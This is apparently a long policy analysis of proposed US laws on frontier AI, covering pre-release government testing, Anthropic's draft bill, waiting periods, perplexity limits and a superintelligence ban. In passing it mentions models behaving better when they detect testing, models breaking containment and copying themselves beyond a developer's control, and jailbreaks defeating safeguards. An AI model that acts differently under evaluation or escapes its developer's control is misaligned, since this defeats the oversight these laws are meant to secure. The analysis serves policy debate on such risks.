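The American AI Security Act is narrower, but it would give the results of a review more force. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models". A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, or before deploying it after a substantial modification. The developer would also have to describe the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

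| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Energy Department | NSA |
| Risks examined | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, scheming, civil liberties, labour markets | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time limit | None | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| Condition for release | Taking part in the programme | Generally, carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
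| If the tester runs late | Unclear | The developer may release the model |

The House bill would require the early access that is voluntary under President Trump's June order, and would let the NSA ask for changes. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer said the government should be the one to say "This is OK" or "Make these changes" before a release.

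### Why the missed deadline matters so much

If the NSA receives a model on March 1, extends its review and has not finished by April 30, the developer has no recommendation to follow and can release the model. An alarming early result would probably lead the agency to finish quickly, so this exception matters most for a model that nobody has had time to test properly.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law contained a similar exception. CAISI would have had to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that such a requirement is weakest when the agency has the least capacity. CAISI could only have given advice under the blueprint, so the House bill is stronger when a review finishes on time, but the two are equally weak when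 it is late. A later Congress could also make the House bill ineffective without repealing it, by underfunding the reviewers.

Requiring an agency decision before release can also cause delays. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act within its review period, normally 90 days. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the agency had to reach a decision on each chemical before production could start. Reviews then regularly ran past 90 days, and manufacturers complained about the backlog.

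If the government's silence counts as permission, a developer gains by answering questions slowly or submitting several models at once. If it counts as refusal, officials gain by waiting, because the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but would rarely notice a delay to a harmless one. A company in a dispute with the administration might then wait indefinitely.

The Senate bill doesn't specify which of these defaults applies, which is a serious flaw. If taking part includes waiting for the tests, the Energy Department could hold up every new model by doing nothing. Otherwise, a developer could release a model the same day it hands over the weights. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, so the department might well be slow.

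Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The House bill already has one such extension, after which permission is automatic. Congress could instead make the default depend on what is known about a model. A minor update to a model that had passed review could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. A model that had crossed a danger threshold in its developer's own tests would have to wait for the agency's decision, and the developer could ask a court to set a deadline if the agency stalled.

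### How much reviewing there would be

Suppose one developer releases four models in seven weeks and each needs a 30-day review. That makes 120 review-days in 49 days, or about 2.4 reviews under way at once. Five developers releasing models at that pace would need about 12 reviews at once.

If each review occupied a team of 10 specialists, the agency would need about 122 specialists. CAISI's current budget could pay for roughly 40 at most, enough for four teams. Four teams could finish six or seven reviews in seven weeks, so about two thirds of the models would be released without review under the House bill. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its specialists already have other work.

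Extending each deadline to 60 days would help with a temporary rush, but not if developers kept submitting models faster than the teams could review them. The queue would then grow until reviews missed the new deadline too. The agency could instead cut each review to less than 10 days, but that would leave little time for the harder tests.

A better solution is to review fewer models, but thoroughly. If three of every four releases were minor variants that did not need a new review, the five developers would create only about three reviews at a time, which four teams could handle. Whether the agency could keep up would therefore depend largely on the definition of "substantial modification". The definition would need to exclude enough updates to keep the workload manageable without letting a developer add dangerous abilities through a series of small updates.

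Money is less of an obstacle. AVERI's budget implies $460,000 a year per specialist, so 122 people would cost about $56 million a year. That is more than five times CAISI's budget but well below the $100 million a year that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given it. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be the main expenses, because running tests on a finished model takes relatively little computing power.

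The wait would probably be a bigger burden on developers than the paperwork. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, which suggests how short a lead can be. A 60-day review would use up about a third of that lead. A developer could save time by submitting a model before finishing its safeguards, but the NSA would then test a different version from the one the public would get.

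### Government or private testers

Gottheimer's argument for government testers is strongest on classified threats, which private testers without clearances cannot judge. The government has the classified knowledge and secure computers, but Khan warns that it lacks the arrangements for using them to test models, including clearances for the testers and channels for sharing classified data between agencies. She thinks setting these up could be harder than gathering the intelligence was.

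The choice of agency also affects how much expertise the testers have. The NSA specialises in communications and computer networks, so it is well placed to judge cyber capabilities but less suited to judging biological ones. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and some of its laboratories also study biology, so it suits the broader Senate bill. Neither agency employs many people who have trained frontier models. Faster government hiring would not close the pay gap with developers, although private testers need not follow federal pay scales.

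Khan gives two reasons to prefer government testers. First, developers would not pay them, so they would avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. Second, there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker to set up than a new private industry. Certified private assessors make most sense when officials have too much work to do themselves, as with the many cloud services that federal agencies buy. The second reason is weaker if each developer releases a model every couple of weeks, and Khan accepts that a mixed system would be reasonable if the number of models grew.

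A tester that is independent of developers can still be biased. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce suspended Fable. The agency also hacks foreign computers, so it might want to use a hacking model it was supposed to make safer. A government tester with few staff would have to hire from the companies it examines. Khan recommends rules that keep former employees away from their old firms' models, and cooling-off periods when officials leave for industry.

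It would be sensible for officials with security clearances to test for weapons and cyber capabilities, and for independent verification organizations or other outside assessors to examine how a company runs its safety programme. The Senate bill allows this, because it calls for independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". Congress should still prevent developers from controlling the private assessors' pay.

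### What a test can show

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. Testers who fail to draw out an ability may have used the wrong prompts or given the model poor tools, and someone else may succeed a month later. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

Testing can likewise give the government a usefully rough estimate of how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat, but it cannot certify that nobody will defeat them. Suppose testers try to get past the safeguards 10,000 times and never succeed. If their attempts are a fair sample of what attackers will do, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 attempts would work. At that rate, up to about 300 of a million attempts after release could still succeed. Attackers also share methods, so one success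 can quickly become thousands. The GAO addressed model safeguards in a November 2026 report.

Some of the tests do not exist yet. According to Khan, there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even cyber and weapons capabilities lack a standard measure. The House bill is easier to carry out because it concentrates on cyber and weapons risks, which testers have at least begun to measure. The Senate bill would also have officials judge whether a system might escape human control or approach superintelligence. Those questions may matter more, but the department could probably answer them only tentatively within 360 days.

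A test before release can also come too late. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had prompted an unreleased model to attempt advanced attacks, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's similar incidents also began in testing environments. A review that begins shortly before release would not have prevented either company's incidents.

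The Senate bill partly solves this. The Energy Department could demand a model's weights as soon as they existed and test them while the company was still using the model only internally. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop internal use. A company could refuse to take part, pay the daily fine and keep using the model for its own research.

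Developers have also proposed letting outside evaluators watch internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. These evaluators could notice a dangerous experiment while it was happening, but the company could deny them access unless Congress required it.

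Government tests would also carry risks. An official who prompts a model to attack computer systems runs the same risk of an escape that OpenAI did. Giving the government a copy of the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Testers could do much of their work on the developer's computers, and Congress could allow transfers of weights only for tests that need classified facilities.

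### Licensing by another name

Opponents can fairly call both bills steps towards licensing. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog, calls the Senate bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that prediction, since it would require the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year. But Congress would still have to enact them, and until then the department could not refuse permission to a developer that cooperated.

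The House bill is closer to a licence from the start. A developer that had to make the NSA's changes before selling its product might see little difference between a recommendation and a refusal. The main difference from a licence is that the developer can go ahead without approval if the agency doesn't respond in time. This exception makes the bill weak as a safety measure, but it is also the best answer to the objection that the bill amounts to a licence.

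Gottheimer replies that the proposal "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" and that a voluntary scheme covers only companies that choose to join. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Gottheimer, 2026), he accepted that some developers had worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that "there are bad actors out there." His argument is a good reason for a duty that covers every American developer. It is less convincing for a foreign developer that publishes its weights online, because American officials could not make it wait or easily collect a fine from it.

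The changes the NSA could demand under the House bill matter more than whether the bill counts as licensing. The burden would be modest if the agency recommended blocking one method of attack, but removing a model's programming skills could destroy the product. Congress could limit the agency's power by requiring it to give written reasons, to recommend only changes that address the listed risks, and to defend its recommendations before a judge with access to classified evidence.

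Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau and colleagues, but mandatory testing also has Republican supporters. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-TN) released in March 2026 has sections on an evaluation programme and a duty to participate, under the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, according to her office's contents list. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A testing bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and his June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

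## Anthropic's draft bill and proposals to slow AI development by law

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a dangerous model. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much stronger rules. He wants the government to be able to block training, and he wants companies to wait before they use their newest models to build better ones. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable models may become. Two members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

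### The June framework and the October draft

In June, Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, its proposals for a federal law, along with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. It would therefore cover such a developer if it spent $2 billion a year on AI research and sold nothing, but the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would not apply to that developer.

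These developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, have at least one independent evaluator review the findings, and protect their model weights and training systems. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic also told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

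Politico published the draft bill on October 16. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it translates the framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. The bill would protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not, and would require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement seems to cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

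Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft sets no standards for them. Even if its fee is fixed, an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat did.

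Anthropic's draft bill would require an evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Read literally, this would let an evaluator that discovered the danger on day 2 of a 30-day assessment wait until day 33 to report it. The FRONTIER Act starts the 72 hours when the assessor determines that the danger exists.

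Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A state court might be unable to grant such an order under the draft.

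Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the June framework had made preemption conditional on federal rules at least as strong as its own. He judged the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

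### Stopping a model through a court

The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's law uses the same figures, but it also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

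Commerce would first have to write a detailed determination that the model posed such a risk and that no alternative would prevent the harm. It would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce won, the judge could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

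Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would presumably consider it anyway, because Commerce would already have had to prove the danger. The omission would matter most in close cases, where it would favour the developer.

A court takes longer to act than an official, though perhaps not much longer. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the Commerce Secretary in June, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the Secretary served it. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side. The longest delay would probably come before Commerce went to court, while it gathered enough evidence to convince a judge who would not have to defer to its experts.

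Cimino compared the procedure to the one for imminent dangers at a workplace, in which the Labor Secretary has to ask a district court for an order to stop the danger. The judge can issue the order without notifying the employer first, but it then lasts at most five days. Under federal mining law, by contrast, an inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out at once, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterwards.

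A dangerous model is more like the mine if the harm can spread before a judge rules. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, or an escaped agent has copied itself to other computers, a later order against the developer cannot undo the copying. A mistaken suspension also does harm, but the government can lift it.

The suspension of Fable 5 is the best argument for involving a judge. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to explain how the jailbreak put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that much weaker models reproduced the exploit. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost. Congress could get most of the benefits of both speed and judicial review by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately for about five days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act would keep a model offline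 for up to 45 days before a court could review the evidence.

It is also unclear whether the government would have to go to court to suspend a model. The draft bars any other department, agency or officer from suspending one, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Commerce kept the power it used in June, an official who wanted to act quickly could use that instead.

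### Why Bullock called the draft weaker

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other developers had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways, its emergency power and its rulemaking. He called rulemaking very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in the draft. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes both criticisms at length.

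Without rulemaking, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since states could not act either, only Congress could tighten the rules. That is a poor proposal from a company that expects AI to improve very quickly.

Bullock also thought it strange that evaluators would not need a government licence. He expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, and he considers licensing the bare minimum for preventing that kind of competition.

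He acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still limit rulemaking and shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Anthropic had good reason to worry about this, since Commerce had suspended two of its models four months earlier. That worry is a good reason to involve a court, but a much weaker reason to allow self-certified evaluators, since a licensing rule gives officials little direct control over a developer.

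Bullock preferred the draft's provisions on evaluators' access to information, although he thought they might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Hashim also praised the draft's rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But both thought a bill written in October should have been stronger than a compromise from July, because public concern about AI had grown so much over the summer.

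### What Amodei added in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model every time they started to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

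Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", following a defined administrative process. This ground is much broader than the imminent catastrophe in the October draft, and Amodei did not say that only a court could act. He also wanted testers to be licensed, while the draft called only for registration. On state law, he wrote that a federal bill should mainly be a floor, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

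An assessment before training would have to rely on smaller models and on the company's plans for security and monitoring, because there would be no finished model to test. But unlike a test just before release, it could stop a company from training a model whose weights it could not protect.

Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's SB 53 but keeps a separate safety policy. He also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal right of access would help if Congress defined it precisely.

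The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the government's power to block models but thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure the models' risks well. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, go further and argue that officials who review models one by one may end up legitimizing dangerous work, according to Common Dreams (2026).

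### How much time a waiting period would buy

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency increase it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models.

Research would continue with the previous model, so the wait costs less time than its length suggests. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, and so lose 20 days:

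time lost = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model tripled the speed of research, they would lose 40 days. The loss recurs with each generation, so six generations at 20 days each would total 120 days.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasters ran the model with and without a restriction and compared when AI gained various abilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the median results, which are highly uncertain.

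| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

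Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small mainly because research continues in the meantime. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale work is continuing and will offset part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

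Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both assessments can be right, since six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals and still barely change when dangerous models arrive.

These estimates suggest that a law should restrict how companies use new models in research, because delaying the start of a training run achieves very little while research continues. They also suggest that 60 days is too short for Amodei's purpose, since he argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If 60 days of waiting gains 126 days, gaining a year would take at least 174 days of waiting, and probably more, because Gould and Bostock's figures show a smaller gain per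 day for the longer wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

With a longer wait, the United States would lose more of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, so a delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of it if Chinese developers kept their pace. ChinaTalk argues that they would slow down too, because they learn from American models and methods. It estimates that without those they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that restricting American research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could be, so it wants an agreement with China.

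The rule would also be hard to define. A company could improve its models in small steps and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check who was using a new model and for what, so the waiting period depends heavily on that part of Amodei's plan. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Chips are easier to count, though an inspector would still have to know what they were being used for.

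### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

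A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives four consecutive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would be a minimum perplexity.

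Perplexity is a single number that a developer can calculate with little compute, and it measures the trained model directly, whereas a compute threshold is based only on the resources used in training. But Pachocki listed four difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, the number does not correspond to any particular danger, it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

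Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model has a perplexity of 4 on a passage of 100 tokens, another model that gives the passage the same probability but divides it into 50 tokens has a perplexity of 16. An inspector could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts.

Deliberate cheating is harder to correct. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Inspectors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they examined the training data and methods.

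A limit that covered only pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning and other stages it didn't cover. This is the most serious weakness, because Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that can automate AI research.

They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using fully. Progress could then jump if someone stole the methods or the companies dropped the limit. They still favour the proposal as a start, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply, but Pachocki did not name one.

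### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) reject a managed slowdown. On September 3, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough.

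Their summary defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or are capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The first part is very broad. Current models already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, so the bill would need to specify which tasks count and which humans the systems should be compared with. The second part describes a danger that officials could not safely test for.

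A developer also cannot know before training whether a model will cross either line. Most of the practical effect would therefore come from the temporary pause, which would stop development before anyone had to make that judgement. The pause would also have by far the largest downside of any proposal here, because companies and the public would lose the benefits of better models for as long as Congress took to agree on permanent rules.

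Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and developers can make it safe. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to negotiate with China, and resume research slowly if the talks failed. A permanent American ban would not let research resume in that case unless Congress repealed it.

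### How far authorship should count

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this both by burdening its rivals and by weakening the rules that apply to itself.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary from the political right, argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such ties would be a conflict of interest, but the remedy is to bar evaluators who have them. Amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that under the FRONTIER Act, a new company may run out of money while awaiting review if only a few assessors qualify and each review takes months. Anthropic's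 June framework avoids much of this problem by exempting small developers.

The effect of a waiting period on competition depends on which models it covers. If it applied only to models stronger than any that already existed, it would slow the leader and help the others catch up. Applying it to every company's new models would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic currently leads the race it wants to slow, so the second design would suit it well.

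The charge of weak rules fits the October draft better than the November principles. The draft's main departures from the FRONTIER Act would all have reduced what the government could do to Anthropic. The November principles would expose the company to licensed testers, blocked training runs, stricter state laws and lawsuits, but they were set out in an essay, which binds nobody. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original date for the delayed training run, and that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

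A company's authorship is a much stronger reason to doubt claims that only the company can check, such as how strong its safeguards are or why it delayed a model, than to doubt a proposal that outsiders can examine. The case for a longer waiting period, for example, rests on published modelling by critics of Anthropic. Developers also know things that legislators need to know, including how they use models in their own research. A company's draft is most likely to mislead through what it leaves out, but comparing the October text with the FRONTIER Act was enough to show that it left out licences and rulemaking.

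Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. He has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock thinks the essay is very good but doesn't believe the promise, because the October draft is the only federal bill he has seen Anthropic support. Bullock proposes that others write the strong bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

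## The Senate duty-of-care talks and the SAFE AI Act outline

Most federal AI bills list what a frontier developer must do. Congress could instead require developers to take reasonable care, and let federal officials judge whether they do. In September 2026 three senators negotiated a bill based on such a duty of care, but the talks stalled before they published any text. In November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, under which the Commerce Department would evaluate frontier models. The next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could take up either idea.

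### What the senators were negotiating

The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune (R-SD), Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz (R-TX) and Amy Klobuchar (D-MN). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. They did not introduce one, so the known terms come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters.

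*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and sent government auditors to test its products. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

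Anthropic's October draft would require Commerce to win in court before it could stop a model. Under the senators' plan, as Rozen describes it, the government could have acted faster because the company would have had to sue after the model was stopped. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

Government auditors would not depend on developers for their pay, but there would be few of them unless Congress raised CAISI's budget, so the Secretary would have to choose whom to audit. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditing only some developers need not be a great loss. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment by the economists who ran the audit trial there, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Pollution barely fell, partly because officials had already been using their judgment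 to visit the worst polluters. An AI regulator would need similar knowledge of which developers to worry about, and would get much of it from incident reports and whistleblowers.

### Why the talks stalled

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell (D-WA), the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The senators may also have disagreed about scope. Cruz described the bill as a response to biological and nuclear threats, while Cantwell wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks as well.

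They also had little time. The House planned to sit for only one week before the November 3 elections, and the Senate for three. Cruz had already cancelled one markup, a committee session to amend and vote on bills, before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. In mid-September President Trump said that existing powers over AI were adequate, which gave Republicans less reason to spend Senate time on a bill he might veto.

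*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### What the coalition letter demanded

While the talks were still going on, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, dated September 16. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. They set out three demands as a minimum:

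- the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards
- independent audits should be mandatory, and evaluators should examine models before companies deploy them, including for internal use
- federal law should be a floor that leaves states free to add stricter rules

The senators' plan partly met the demand for audits, since officials could have tested products without a developer's consent. Its preemption clause conflicted with the demand for a federal floor, at least for the risks it covered. Whether the plan met the demand for government standards depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish. If Congress left the word undefined, each developer would first define it in its own safety framework, and officials would have to dispute those definitions case by case. The letter does not specify what the standards should contain either, so deciding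 that, the hardest part of the work, would remain under both approaches.

### How a duty of care differs from a list of steps

American workplace safety law uses both specific rules and a general duty. One rule requires builders to protect workers from falls of six feet or more, and an inspector can check the height with a tape measure. The general duty requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, including hazards that no specific rule covers.

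With a list of requirements, a developer knows in advance what it has to do, but the list goes out of date, and a developer can complete every item while ignoring a danger that is not on it. Under a duty of care, the precautions required change as knowledge does. Once researchers publish a cheap way to stop a particular jailbreak, a developer that doesn't use it starts to look careless, without Congress having to amend the law. But developers are less certain what the duty requires. Two officials can disagree about the same conduct, and a cautious company may spend heavily on precautions that nobody would have required.

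The word "reasonable" also limits what the duty demands. Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-WA) has proposed federal charters under which AI companies would have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Under a literal reading, a company would breach a duty to prevent harm whenever harm occurred, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

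### A developer that followed its framework

Suppose a developer's framework requires experts to spend 500 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards before release, and also requires a filter that blocks known requests for help with attacks on power grids. The developer does both, reports the results accurately and releases the model. A month later, criminals get past the filter and cause a blackout that does $5 billion in damage.

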